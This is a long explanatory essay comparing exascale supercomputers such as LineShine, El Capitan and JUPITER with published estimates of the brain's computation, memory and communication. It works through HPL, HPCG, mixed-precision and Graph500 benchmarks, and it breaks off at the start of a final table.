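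Jülich got its exascale machine two years after the Human Brain Project ended. JUPITER Booster reached 1.000 exaFLOP/s in November 2025, becoming the fourth exascale machine on the list and the first outside the United States, according to TOP500's *November 2025* (2025). In the same edition, a new measurement raised El Capitan's score to 1.809 exaFLOP/s. LineShine then took first place with the scores reported in TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026), and the top ten machines were still the same in November 2026.

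| Machine | Country | First exascale score on the list | HPL speed in November 2026 (exaFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | China | 2026 | 2.198 |
| El Capitan | United States | 2024 | 1.809 |
| Frontier | United States | 2022 | 1.353 |
| Aurora | United States | 2024 | 1.012 |
| JUPITER Booster | Germany | 2025 | 1.000 |

Markram also came close in forecasting how much power exascale machines would use. He expected the first one to draw around 20 megawatts, a million times the brain's 20 watts. LineShine draws 42.2 megawatts, or about 19 megawatts per exaFLOP/s.

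### LineShine's speed divided by each estimate

The table below divides LineShine's HPL speed, 2.198 × 10^18 FLOP/s, by the main estimates for the brain. Moravec's estimate of 10^14 calculations a second converts to about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, which gives a ratio of 73,000. Counting each calculation as a whole FLOP would reduce the ratio to 22,000.

| Brain estimate | FLOP/s | LineShine's speed as a multiple |
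|---|---|---|
| Freitas, spikes counted as bits | 10^12 | 2,200,000 |
| Moravec, from the retina | 3 × 10^13 | 73,000 |
| Carlsmith, probably enough for human tasks | 10^15 | 2,200 |
| Kurzweil, synapses at their maximum rate | 10^16 | 220 |
| Top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range | 10^17 | 22 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, spiking network as listed | 10^18 | 2.2 |
| The same network, recalculated from its inputs | 10^19 | 0.22 |
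| Dettmers, with computation in dendrites | 1.075 × 10^21 | 0.002 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, electrophysiology | 10^22 | 0.0002 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, metabolome | 10^25 | 0.0000002 |

Most of these comparisons would come out the same for any of the five machines, because the fastest is only 2.2 times as fast as the slowest. JUPITER's speed is at least ten times every estimate up to 10^17. Dettmers's figure is nearly 500 times LineShine's speed and the electrophysiological figure is about 4,500 times its speed, so a machine twice as fast as LineShine would still fall short of both.

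The choice of machine matters only for estimates between 1 and 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Sandberg and Bostrom list 10^18 FLOP/s for a spiking network, which JUPITER equals and LineShine doubles. However, their own inputs give 10^19, which no machine reaches on HPL. The popular claim that exascale equals the brain is therefore closest to literally true for this one level of simulation, and even there it depends on a figure that may be ten times too low.

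Exascale was never an especially important threshold for performing the tasks people do. The first petascale computer began running in 2008 and matched Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s fourteen years before Frontier appeared on the list. The Swiss system Alps, now in tenth place, reaches 0.435 exaFLOP/s, about four times the top of his mechanistic range. Carlsmith left a small chance that the tasks need more than 10^21 FLOP/s, in which case all five machines are hundreds of times too slow.

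### Why HPL flatters a machine

All of these ratios use HPL, a benchmark that gives a computer nearly ideal conditions. It times the machine as it solves n equations in n unknowns with random coefficients. The program removes one unknown after another by subtracting multiples of one equation from the others, which takes about (2/3) × n^3 operations. The score is that number divided by the time.

With ten million equations, for example, the table has 10^14 coefficients and fills 800 terabytes of memory. Solving the equations takes about 6.7 × 10^20 operations, or five minutes at LineShine's HPL speed. The machine performs nearly seven million operations per coefficient.

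The program exploits this by working on square blocks. Multiplying two blocks with 1,000 numbers on each side takes two billion operations on two million inputs, or 1,000 operations for every number the processor fetches. The order of the work is also largely predictable, so engineers can have the next block loaded while the processor works on the current one. They may also choose the number of equations, and a larger problem usually scores better because the arithmetic grows faster than the amount of data sent between processors.

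A processor simulating spiking neurons does much less arithmetic with each number it fetches. If the average neuron fires 0.29 times a second, a computer that works only when spikes arrive needs a given synaptic weight about once every three and a half seconds. It fetches the weight and adds it to a voltage. The weights it needs next depend on which neurons have just fired. The HPCG benchmark also reuses little data, and LineShine's score on it is far below the spiking-network estimate of 10^18.

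HPL is a better guide to how fast a machine will run the AI programs that already do some human tasks. Like HPL, artificial neural networks mostly multiply large, dense blocks of numbers. Even so, a machine that does well on HPL won't necessarily run such a network near peak speed.

Machines differ in how much of their peak speed they can use, even on dense algebra. El Capitan's peak is 2.821 exaFLOP/s according to its laboratory, as reported in Scientific American's *China’s LineShine supercomputer tops global rankings*. Its HPL score is 64% of that peak, compared with 80% for LineShine. El Capitan would rank first on peak speed alone.

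### How precision changes the count

The HPL scores also count only 64-bit operations, which need larger circuits than lower-precision ones. A 64-bit number has 53 significant binary digits, and a multiplier has to combine each digit of one number with each digit of the other, which makes 2,809 pairs. The common 16-bit format has 11 significant digits, which make 121 pairs. Engineers can therefore fit many more 16-bit multipliers on a chip, and each 16-bit number takes up a quarter of the memory.

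The mixed-precision test HPL-MxP measures what a machine gains from this. It uses the same kind of equations as HPL, but the computer does most of the elimination at low precision, which yields an approximate solution. It then works out how far that solution misses and corrects it, repeating the step until the answer is as accurate as a 64-bit one. Each correction takes a number of operations proportional to n^2, very few beside the n^3 of the elimination, so nearly all the work runs at the faster rate. These were the leading scores in June 2026, as TOP500 gave them:

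| Machine | HPL (exaFLOP/s) | HPL-MxP (exaFLOP/s) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | 1.809 | 16.7 | 9.2 times |
| Aurora | 1.012 | 11.6 | 11.5 times |
| Frontier | 1.353 | 11.4 | 8.4 times |
| LineShine | 2.198 | 7.92 | 3.6 times |

LineShine drops to fourth because it has only general-purpose processors and no separate chips for low-precision work. Experts told Reuters that, partly for this reason, its first place does not make it the world's fastest computer for AI (The Express Tribune, 2026).

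Forecasts that exascale would arrive in 2018 were right if lower-precision operations count, but four years early if only high-precision ones do. In 2018 the American machine Summit performed 1.8 × 10^18 lower-precision operations a second while analysing genetic data. In 2020 the Japanese machine Fugaku reached 1.42 exaFLOP/s on an earlier version of the mixed-precision test, compared with only 0.442 exaFLOP/s on HPL.

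Precision makes less difference to the comparison with the brain. El Capitan's mixed-precision score is 17 times the listed estimate for a spiking network and 1.7 times the recalculated estimate of 10^19, which the machine exceeds only at mixed precision. Dettmers's estimate is still about 64 times the mixed-precision score, and the electrophysiology estimate is 600 times the score. The score is also close to 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, Christiano's estimate of the most computation the brain's supply of ATP could support.

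Precision matters far more when the machine is a single chip. Nvidia rates its B200, a chip that many AI data centres use, at about 4.5 × 10^15 operations a second with 8-bit numbers and about 4 × 10^13 with 64-bit ones. One B200 therefore provides more than four times Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s if brain-like work needs only 8-bit precision, but only a twenty-fifth of that figure if the work needs 64-bit precision.

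Synapses probably need very little numerical precision. The 4.7 bits in the study that Carlsmith cites correspond to about 26 distinguishable strengths, and an 8-bit number can represent 256. Synapses are also unreliable, and many often release no chemicals when a spike arrives. Storing a synapse's strength to sixteen decimal digits would be pointless, since its effect varies so much from one spike to the next.

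Low precision causes more trouble when a computer adds up many small effects. Suppose it stores a neuron's voltage as one of 256 evenly spaced values across a range of 100 millivolts. The values are about 0.4 millivolts apart, so an input of 0.1 millivolts disappears when the computer rounds the result. A thousand such inputs could arrive one after another without changing the stored voltage, although together they would make a real neuron fire. Learning has the same problem if each experience changes a synapse by less than the gap between stored values. AI engineers usually deal with this by multiplying at 8 or 16 bits and keeping the running totals at higher precision. A machine doing the brain's tasks could probably do the same, so the low-precision scores are the better ones to compare with brain estimates like 10^15.

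Low precision is harder to justify for detailed biological simulations. A program that follows ion channels updates each voltage many thousands of times for every second of brain activity, so small rounding errors can build up. It may need 32 or 64 bits for much of its work, and so may not get the tenfold speedup that some machines show on HPL-MxP. Exascale machines also fall furthest short of the speed needed for these simulations.

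## How do memory size and bandwidth change the comparison?

One modern AI chip can exceed Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for human tasks, but storing one byte for each of the brain's synapses would take more than 500 of those chips. An exascale machine has enough memory for all the synapses. Its speed relative to the brain depends mostly on whether its program rereads every synapse at each time step or only the ones that have just received a spike.

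### Operations per byte

A computer does arithmetic on its processor chip and keeps most of its data on separate memory chips. In the fastest designs, engineers stack memory chips beside the processor and connect each stack to it through a limited number of pins. One recent type has 1,024 data pins per stack, each carrying up to 9.8 billion bits a second (Ma and Patterson, 2026, *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*), so each stack has a bandwidth of up to about 1.25 terabytes (1.25 × 10^12 bytes) per second. Engineers call the delays caused by limited bandwidth the memory wall, and *Co-Fabric* (2026), a paper on connecting AI chips, describes it as the main limit on the performance of large AI systems.

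A synapse does not wait for data from memory, because its strength is a physical property of the junction and takes effect as soon as a spike arrives. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (Byrnes, 2023) quotes the AI researcher Jacob Cannell, who describes the brain as combining computation and storage in its synapses. He contrasts this with graphics chips of about 2022, which could do 10^15 low-precision operations a second but fetch only about 10^12 bytes a second from memory, a ratio of 1,000 to 1. Older processors had a ratio close to 1 to 1.

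How much this imbalance slows a program depends on its arithmetic intensity, the number of operations it does for each byte it moves to or from memory. The roofline rule gives the highest speed the program can reach:

attainable speed = the lesser of (peak speed) and (arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth)

NHR PerfLab Seminar's *Why Matrix Processing* (2025) calculates the intensity of two common tasks. Multiplying two square tables of numbers, as HPL does, takes about N/2 operations for every number moved, where N is the number of rows. The seminar describes this task as ideal for computer architects. Multiplying a table by a single column, which it describes as a nightmare for them, takes only about 2 operations per number moved, however large the table is, because the processor uses each entry once.

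LineShine's processor has a peak of 60.3 × 10^12 FLOP/s and a bandwidth of about 4 terabytes per second, so a program needs roughly 15 FLOPs per byte to reach the peak. With 64-bit numbers, which take up eight bytes each, the rule gives these results:

| Task | FLOPs per byte | Speed the memory can support (FLOP/s) | Attainable speed (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table times table, 1,000 rows each | 62.5 | 250 × 10^12 | 60.3 × 10^12 |
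| Table times column | 0.25 | 1 × 10^12 | 1 × 10^12 |

The processor can run at full speed on the first task but at less than 2% of its peak on the second. Adding a synapse's strength to a neuron's voltage resembles the second task. If the strength is stored in four bytes and the processor does one addition with it, the intensity is again 0.25 operations per byte.

### Scores on a memory-limited test

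Like HPL, the HPCG benchmark solves a very large system of equations, but each equation has at most 27 unknowns, which represent one point in a three-dimensional grid and its nearest neighbours. Nearly all the coefficients are therefore zero, and the program stores only the nonzero ones. It starts from a guess and improves it in steps, going through all the stored coefficients at each step.

Dongarra (2025), a computer scientist who helped create both tests, argues that HPL scores no longer track the speed of real applications closely. Arithmetic was expensive in 1979, but today's machines have plenty of it, and most scientific simulations work with tables that are mostly zeros. TOP500's *HPCG* (2026) gives both scores for the leading machines:

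| Machine | HPL (petaFLOP/s) | HPCG (petaFLOP/s) | HPCG as a share of HPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 2,198 | 22.00 | 1.0% |
| El Capitan | 1,809 | 17.41 | 1.0% |
| Fugaku | 442 | 16.00 | 3.6% |
| Frontier | 1,353 | 14.05 | 1.0% |
| Aurora | 1,012 | 5.61 | 0.6% |

El Capitan is four times as fast as Fugaku on HPL but only 9% faster on HPCG. Fugaku, which dates from 2020, has much less computing power relative to its memory bandwidth. Each of its nodes (the separate computers that make up the machine) has a peak of 3.4 × 10^12 FLOP/s and a memory bandwidth of about 1 terabyte per second. A program can therefore reach Fugaku's peak with 3 or 4 FLOPs per byte, compared with 15 on LineShine. The combined bandwidth of Fugaku's almost 159,000 nodes is about 90% of LineShine's.

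A test on a single type of processor isolates the effect of bandwidth more clearly. In 2022 Intel compared versions of a server chip with and without fast stacked memory, which has about four times the bandwidth of ordinary memory. The Next Platform (2022) reported that the faster memory hardly changed the HPL score but raised the HPCG score.

The roofline rule roughly predicts LineShine's HPCG score. For each coefficient, a typical program fetches an eight-byte value and a four-byte number for its position, then does one multiplication and one addition, which is 2 FLOPs for 12 bytes. LineShine's fast memory can supply about 181 petabytes (181 × 10^15 bytes) per second in total, which would allow 30 petaFLOP/s, and the machine achieved 22 petaFLOP/s.

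Brain simulation on LineShine runs at a similar speed. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that simulates a network with as many neurons as a human brain. The program sustained 24.44 petaFLOP/s on 18,432 of the machine's nodes, about 1.1% of those nodes' peak. The researchers found that memory was the main limit on delivering spikes to synapses.

LineShine's HPCG score is a hundredth of its HPL score, but it still exceeds several of the brain estimates. At 2.2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, it is 22 times Carlsmith's central estimate for human tasks and about twice Kurzweil's 10^16. It is below the 10^17 at the top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range and a forty-fifth of the 10^18 that Sandberg and Bostrom list for a spiking network. These ratios are probably too low for programs that reuse their data well, as many AI programs do.

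### Storing and reading 10^14 synapses

Each of LineShine's 22,680 nodes has 64 gigabytes of fast memory, with a bandwidth of about 8 terabytes per second, and 512 gigabytes of slower memory. The whole machine therefore has about 1.5 petabytes of fast memory and 11.6 petabytes of slower memory. Storing the strengths of 10^14 synapses at four bytes each takes 0.4 petabytes, about a quarter of the fast memory.

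The program also has to record which neuron each synapse leads to and how long the signal takes to get there. That might double or triple the storage, to between 0.8 and 1.2 petabytes, which still fits. In practice, Feng and colleagues needed at least 4,608 nodes to hold their model of 10^14 synapses, even with memory-saving methods. Together, those nodes have 2.7 petabytes of fast and slow memory.

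Reading the synapses is harder than storing them. A program that updates every synapse each millisecond has to read the whole 0.4 petabytes a thousand times a second, or 400 petabytes per second. The fast memory can supply 181 petabytes per second, so the simulation would run at least 2.2 times slower than the brain. Tests suggest that the actual bandwidth is somewhat lower. Lockwood, who keeps technical notes on supercomputers, lists a measured 450 gigabytes per second for each memory stack, or about 163 petabytes per second for the whole machine.

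Most of that reading is unnecessary, because few synapses receive a spike in any given millisecond. If each synapse receives one spike a second and the program reads its strength only then, the traffic falls a thousandfold, to 0.4 petabytes per second. Memory is less efficient at these scattered reads because it delivers data in blocks. Ma and Patterson list a block size of 32 bytes for a current type of stacked memory. If the program used only four bytes of each block, the traffic would be eight times as high.

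| What the program reads | Petabytes per second | Share of LineShine's fast bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| Every synapse, each millisecond | 400 | 221% |
| Synapses that receive a spike | 0.4 | 0.2% |
| The same, in 32-byte blocks | 3.2 | 1.8% |

The program must still update every neuron at each step. If it reads and writes 16 bytes for each of 86 billion neurons every millisecond, the traffic is about 2.8 petabytes per second. This traffic and the scattered reads together would use less than 4% of the available bandwidth.

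The same machine therefore has either half the bandwidth it needs or more than 25 times that bandwidth, depending on how the programmer writes the simulation. Lower precision can also make the machine fast enough, because at one byte per synapse, reading every synapse each millisecond takes only 100 petabytes per second, which LineShine's fast memory can supply.

A larger synapse count is harder to handle because the data no longer fits in the fast memory. At four bytes each, Carlsmith's upper figure of 10^15 synapses would need 4 petabytes, nearly three times the fast memory's capacity. Lockwood's measurements imply that the slower memory supplies about 11 petabytes per second across the machine, so if all the synapses were stored there, reading each of them once would take about a third of a second. A program that read them all for every simulated millisecond would run about 350 times slower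 than the brain. A program that read only the active synapses could in principle keep up, provided it stored them so that each block of memory it read contained mostly useful data.

These calculations ignore traffic between nodes, which is a separate limit. Zanichelli and colleagues concluded that memory capacity and the bandwidth between processors, rather than raw processing speed, are now the main hardware obstacles to simulating a mammal's brain.

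### The same test on one AI chip

Nvidia's B200 delivers more than four times Carlsmith's central estimate at 8-bit precision. But it has only 180 gigabytes of memory, with a bandwidth of about 8 terabytes per second, roughly that of a whole LineShine node. Storing 10^14 values at one byte each takes 100 terabytes, or the memory of about 560 chips. At four bytes each, it takes about 2,200 chips.

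If each synapse receives one spike a second, reading one byte per spike takes 100 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, which 13 B200s can supply. A forecaster could therefore say that hardware equal to a brain is a quarter of a B200 based on arithmetic, 13 B200s based on bandwidth, or 560 based on memory capacity.

Bandwidth also limits the chip on ordinary AI work. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of one) at a time and must use its stored values again for each token. Ma and Patterson explain that the speed of writing therefore depends on memory speed, while the speed of reading the user's question usually depends on arithmetic speed, because the chip can process all the question's tokens together.

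Suppose a model has 100 billion values of one byte each, and the chip uses all of them for every token. Reading them from memory once takes 12.5 milliseconds, so the chip can generate at most 80 tokens a second for one user. At two operations per value, it performs 1.6 × 10^13 operations a second, less than 0.4% of its peak. If the chip answers 100 users at once, it can use each value 100 times after fetching it, which raises the share to about 36% of peak, ignoring the extra memory each conversation uses. HPL is therefore a much better guide to how fast a machine trains a model or serves many people than to how fast it answers one person.

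### Does human ability need 10^14 stored values?

A machine that does human tasks may not need a separate value for every synapse. Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that it needs far fewer. He gave a 75% chance that one gaming computer with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, which has 24 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 1 terabyte per second, would be enough to run a human-level AI at human speed, once people knew how to build one. By "human-level" he meant that the AI could invent new science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann could.

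He guessed that at least a tenth of the cortex mainly stores the kind of information that a language model of 2022 contained, such as grammar, vocabulary and facts about celebrities and insects. He estimated that this information could be compressed into about 10^10 bits. Scaling up to the whole cortex gives 10^11 bits, or roughly 10 gigabytes. As a check, he calculated that a person who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would reach about the same total, and even that rate seemed high to him.

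By this estimate, the brain has about 1,000 synapses for every bit it stores. Byrnes attributed the excess to synapses both storing information and computing with it. If the brain uses one piece of information in 1,000 calculations, it may need 1,000 synapses to hold it. For example, the visual cortex probably has to learn edge detection separately for each small patch of the scene, while a computer can store one edge detector and apply it everywhere. The graphics card could read all 10 gigabytes a hundred times a second, while people seem to use only a small part of their memory at any moment.

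Cannell objected in the online discussion of *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI* that the amount of information is a poor guide to the size of an efficient circuit. Compact storage usually requires more computation, because the machine has to use much of the compressed data to recover any one part of it. With a larger, sparser network, it can look up only the relevant data. In his view, an efficient brain-like network would keep its 10^14 synapses, and reading them would take about 10^14 bytes per second, the bandwidth of 100 such cards. Storing the synapses at one byte each would take more than 4,000 of the cards.

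Byrnes doubted that the brain's large memory saves it any computation, and compared the brain with the language model GPT-3. One pass forwards and backwards through GPT-3 takes about 3 × 10^11 FLOPs. If the cortex performs 10^14 FLOP/s, and a tenth of it works on language and concepts for 0.3 seconds to produce one thought, that thought takes 3 × 10^12 FLOPs. By this measure GPT-3 needs a tenth as many FLOPs per thought as the brain, the opposite of what Cannell's argument predicts. The comparison is weak evidence, however, because it assumes that one pass through GPT-3 is equivalent to one human thought.

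Another commenter in the same discussion similarly objected that the 10-gigabyte estimate assumes a language model of 2022 already stored everything that human-level language requires, when how much storage human ability requires is the question in dispute. Windows on Theory's *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate* (2022) suggested a much larger model, with 10 to 100 trillion parameters (the adjustable values a model stores), might be enough for human-level AI if scale is all that is needed. The upper figure equals the usual count of synapses in the brain.

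In 2024, Byrnes raised the upper limit of his estimate from 10 gigabytes to 100 but kept his original odds. A reader had pointed out the case of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. The text of those books alone might take up 3 gigabytes or more. At 100 gigabytes, the information would no longer fit in the graphics card's memory, though it would fit in a B200's.

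He also accepted that a system may need much more storage than its useful information finally takes up. While it learns, it may have to keep track of a huge number of ideas about the world, most of them wrong. Engineers already get better results by training a large model and then shrinking it than by training a small one from the start. If he is right, a machine that only uses what it has learned could be small, but one that keeps learning as people do might need far more memory.

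The dispute matters most for small machines, because human-level AI could need one chip or hundreds depending on which side is right. LineShine could store a value for every synapse in its fast memory, which is enough for either side's estimate.

### Memory improves more slowly than arithmetic

The gap between arithmetic and memory has been growing for years. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, studied 102 chips that Nvidia released up to 2025. They took the best chip of each year and calculated how long each feature took to double:

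| Feature | Doubling time | Growth over ten years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic speed | 1.32 years | 190 times |
| Memory size | 2.66 years | 14 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.68 years | 13 times |

Part of the growth in arithmetic speed was a one-time gain from adding circuits for 16-bit numbers and matrix multiplication. In more recent chips, speed has still grown faster than bandwidth. From the A100, released in 2020, to the B200, 16-bit speed rose about sevenfold and bandwidth about fourfold, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). The gap has grown much more slowly for 64-bit arithmetic, because Nvidia has recently put less 64-bit hardware into its best AI chips.

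Designers can improve memory without raising peak speed. Nvidia's H200 has the same peak speed as the earlier H100, but *FastGRPO* (2025) lists its memory bandwidth as 4.8 terabytes per second, compared with 3.35 for the H100, and describes the increase as a deliberate way to ease the memory bottleneck.

A forecaster who counts only FLOP/s will therefore expect a single chip to reach hardware parity with the brain much earlier than one who also wants room for every synapse. The B200 would need 560 times as much memory to store 10^14 one-byte values. If memory per chip doubled every 2.66 years, that would take about 24 years, until the late 2040s. This estimate could be optimistic, since Ma and Patterson report that progress in ordinary memory chips is slowing. Memory makers used to fit four times as much data on a chip every three to six years, but the latest fourfold gain will take more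 than ten.

Flash, the type of memory phones use for storage, could bring the date forward. Manufacturers are developing stacks of it that would each hold about 512 gigabytes and supply data about as fast as current stacked memory. A chip with eight of these stacks would hold 4 terabytes, so 25 chips could store 10^14 one-byte values. However, flash wears out when it is rewritten often, so it would suit a trained model whose values stay fixed better than one that changes its synapses as it learns.

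Some companies have instead put memory on the processor chip. Groq's chip can read its own memory at about 80 terabytes per second, ten times the B200's bandwidth, but holds only hundreds of megabytes. Storing 10^14 one-byte values would take more than 100,000 of these chips. Cerebras builds a processor the size of a silicon wafer, with tens of gigabytes of memory and petabytes per second of bandwidth. Ma and Patterson note that language models outgrew both designs, and that both companies later had to add external memory.

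The design most like a synapse places small processors inside the memory chips, next to the data they use. This can provide five to ten times the usual bandwidth for the same power. But each processor works with a block of only 32 to 64 megabytes, so programmers must divide a model into many small pieces that rarely need to exchange data. Ma and Patterson consider this too difficult for large language models in data centres, and prefer putting the processors on separate chips close to the memory, where each piece of the model can be about a thousand times larger.

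## How do brains and computers compare in moving signals between parts?

A large computer has to send data between its processors, and between each processor and its memory. In 2015, AI Impacts estimated that the human brain passes 18 to 640 trillion signals a second between neurons. On the standard test of how well computers move data between their parts, the fastest machine follows 410 trillion links a second, which is well within the range for the brain and several times the most likely value. However, the test is easier in some ways than what neurons do. Exascale machines can also do poorly on it. Frontier, for example, follows only about 30 trillion links a second.

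### The Graph500 test

A graph is a network of points, called nodes, joined by links. The Graph500 test measures how fast a computer can search one. Computer scientists first developed it to help the US Department of Defense buy machines for data-heavy work that HPL could not assess, according to SPEC's *854.graph500_s*. It has five steps:

1. The program generates a long list of random links between nodes.
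2. It arranges the list into a network that it can search, spread across the machine's memory.
3. It picks 64 starting nodes at random, each with at least one link.
4. From each starting node it searches outward, first to all the nodes one link away, then to all those two links away, and so on. For each node it reaches, it records the neighbour it came from.
5. It checks these records for errors and divides the number of links by the time the search took.

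The result is the machine's speed in traversed edges per second (TEPS), where an edge is a link. The network in the record run had 35 trillion links, so one search at 410 trillion TEPS takes less than a tenth of a second.

The search involves almost no arithmetic. A node's neighbours may be stored anywhere in the machine, so the processors spend their time looking up scattered memory addresses and sending messages to one another.

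AI Impacts had several reasons for comparing brains and computers on communication. As engineers add processors to a machine, the number of connections needed to keep them all in fast contact grows faster than the number of processors. The brain also seems to use a lot of its resources for communication. AI Impacts estimated that at least 10% of the brain's energy goes into sending signals along axons, which also make up a substantial part of its mass. The brain probably wouldn't have evolved to use so much on communication if it mattered little. Signals between neurons are also easier to count than computations, because nobody knows in detail how the brain represents what it computes.

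AI Impacts described the result as a relatively independent check on the FLOP/s estimates. It doesn't depend on how many FLOPs correspond to each spike, a number that varies a hundredfold in Carlsmith's calculations. But many of the FLOP/s estimates use the same counts of synapses and spikes, so an error in the firing rate would affect both.

### The brain's score

A brain is already a network, so researchers can estimate how many signals cross its links. They would ideally measure how often synapses carry spikes. Grace (2015), in *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*, explained that this was too hard to discover, so AI Impacts used the firing rate of neurons instead:

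Low: 1.8 × 10^14 synapses × 0.1 spikes per second = 0.18 × 10^14 TEPS

High: 3.2 × 10^14 synapses × 2 spikes per second = 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS

The best machine at the time was Sequoia, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, with 23.8 trillion TEPS. Grace concluded that the brain was somewhere between one and thirty times as powerful as the best supercomputer.

Lennie's work on the brain's energy supply makes the top of this range unlikely. The central values used earlier, 2.5 × 10^14 synapses and 0.29 spikes a second, give about 73 trillion TEPS, or three times Sequoia's score.

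### Computers enter the brain's range

The current record dates from November 2025, when NVIDIA reported 410 trillion TEPS from 8,192 of its H100 chips in a Dallas data centre belonging to the cloud company CoreWeave. That is 5.6 times the central estimate for the brain and about two-thirds of the highest estimate. Even at AI Impacts' highest synapse count, the brain would exceed the record only if the average synapse carried more than 1.3 spikes a second.

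In June 2026, CoreWeave's cluster was still first, LineShine second and Fugaku third, according to *スパコンランキングの結果概要* (2026), a summary of the rankings published by Japan's science ministry, MEXT. Fugaku had scored about 204 trillion TEPS a year earlier, according to RIKEN's *Fugaku Tops Graph500 Ranking* (2025), so LineShine must have exceeded that. All three machines are therefore well above 73 trillion TEPS.

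Software accounts for part of the record. In mid-2025 the same cluster appeared on the Graph500 list with 127 trillion TEPS, using 512 nodes (here, separate computers). The record run used about twice as many nodes and scored more than three times as high. Its program leaves each piece of the network where it is stored and sends it small messages, grouped to make better use of the connections. Earlier programs of this kind ran on general-purpose processors, where only hundreds of threads (parallel streams of instructions) could send messages at once. NVIDIA's engineers moved the whole process onto the graphics chips, which let hundreds of thousands of threads do so.

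Communication has improved more slowly than arithmetic. From November 2014 to November 2025 the best Graph500 score rose 17-fold, while the best HPL score rose 54-fold, from 33.8 to 1,809 petaFLOP/s.

Dongarra (2026) reports in *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* that each node of LineShine has a network connection of 1.6 terabits (0.2 terabytes) per second, a fortieth of the bandwidth of its fast memory. The capacity between one half of the machine and the other is at least 3.5 petabits (0.44 petabytes) per second. Suppose the machine simulated a brain with random connections and sent a separate eight-byte message for each of the 73 trillion signals a second. Half the messages would have to cross between the halves, producing 0.29 petabytes of traffic per second. The network could carry this, but with little capacity to spare for bursts of activity.

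A better program would need far less capacity. The average neuron has about 2,900 synapses, and many of the neurons it signals to could be stored together on one node. The program could then send that node one message per spike and look up all the affected synapses there.

### Is following a link worth one spike?

AI Impacts assumed that when a computer follows a link, it does the equivalent of passing on one spike. A spike could carry more information if its exact timing matters, but doubling the number of moments at which a neuron can signal adds only one bit to each message. One of the AI Impacts researchers expected the assumption to be wrong by less than a factor of two.

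A more serious problem is that the score counts every link in the part of the network that the search reaches, including links the program skipped. Once the program has found one route to a node, it can ignore the node's other links to nodes it has already reached. The test network has 16 links for every node, and the search's output needs only one route to each, so in principle a program could skip roughly 15 links in 16. The record machine would then follow about 26 trillion links a second, near the bottom of the brain's range. A brain simulation can't skip links this way, because every spike that arrives at a working synapse may change the voltage of the receiving neuron.

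The timing also differs. Most nodes in the test network are only a few links apart, so the search finishes in a few large rounds, and the program can group many messages together. A simulation that runs as fast as a brain may have to deliver its signals every millisecond. With random connections and 73 trillion signals a second, each node in a 1,024-node cluster would send every other node about 70,000 signals per millisecond. On Fugaku, which used 152,064 nodes for its Graph500 run, each node would send every other node only about three. Networks handle such small messages inefficiently, so a machine with fewer, more powerful nodes has an advantage that its TEPS score may not reflect.

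### Firing rates and signals inside neurons

The estimate also assumes that the average synapse carries spikes as often as the average neuron fires. The two rates differ if busy neurons have unusually many or few synapses. Suppose a tenth of neurons fire twice a second and the rest fire 0.1 times a second, for an average of 0.29. If the busy neurons send signals through three times as many synapses as the others, the average synapse carries 0.58 spikes a second, and the brain's score doubles. If they send signals through a third as many, the rate falls to 0.17. AI Impacts knew of this problem but did not investigate it. Even the doubled score, about 144 trillion TEPS, would be below Fugaku's.

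AI Impacts counted only signals between neurons, and acknowledged that this might underestimate the brain's communication. But a computer can store a whole neuron on one node, so signals within the neuron, such as spikes in its dendrites, would not have to cross the machine's network. They would add to the arithmetic and memory traffic instead. Leaving them out is therefore more reasonable when estimating long-distance communication than when estimating FLOP/s.

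### How alike are the networks?

The brain has far fewer nodes than the test networks and more links. The figures for Fugaku below assume the test's usual 16 links per node:

| Network | Nodes | Links | Links per node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record run, November 2025 | 2.2 trillion | 35 trillion | 16 |
| Fugaku's run | 8.8 trillion | 141 trillion | 16 |
| Human brain | 0.086 trillion | 180 to 320 trillion | 2,100 to 3,700 |

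AI Impacts argued that the number of links per node matters little, because ten connected nodes with ten links each can replace one node with about ninety links. Few of the links are needed to connect the ten nodes to each other. It expected the time per link to grow only with the logarithm of the total number of links. By that rule, the record machine would take about 7% longer per link on a network with 320 trillion links than on the one it searched.

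The rule doesn't account for whether the network fits in memory. The 8,192 H100 chips that set the record have 80 gigabytes each, or about 655 terabytes in total. Even at the low count of 180 trillion synapses, storing the network at four bytes per synapse would take 720 terabytes. The cluster would have to keep some of the network in its slower memory, which would reduce its speed.

The layout of the brain's connections is probably easier for a computer to handle than the test's random links, which AI Impacts considered a particularly difficult case. If more of the brain's connections are local, a programmer can store neighbouring neurons together and send fewer messages across the machine.

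These differences matter most for simulating a brain. AI Impacts interpreted its figure as a lower bound on the communication needed for a simulation that includes individual connections and spikes. A machine that does human tasks in some other way might need far less communication, just as it might need fewer stored values than the brain has synapses.

### Why the conversion to FLOP/s is weak

AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* converts the TEPS range into 0.9 to 33.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s. The conversion uses the ratio of FLOP/s to TEPS in eight supercomputers and assumes that brains share it. Dividing the upper figures shows the ratio:

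33.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s ÷ 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS ≈ 530 FLOP/s per TEPS

The conversion works out to about 530 FLOPs for each spike at a synapse. Carlsmith allowed at most 100 FLOPs for a spike's effect on the receiving cell.

The ratio also varies greatly between machines. The table below shows each machine's HPL speed divided by its Graph500 score, and that ratio multiplied by the central estimate of 73 trillion TEPS. The results are approximate because the two tests did not always use the same number of nodes.

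| Machine | HPL (petaFLOP/s) | Trillion TEPS | FLOP/s per TEPS | Implied brain estimate (FLOP/s) |
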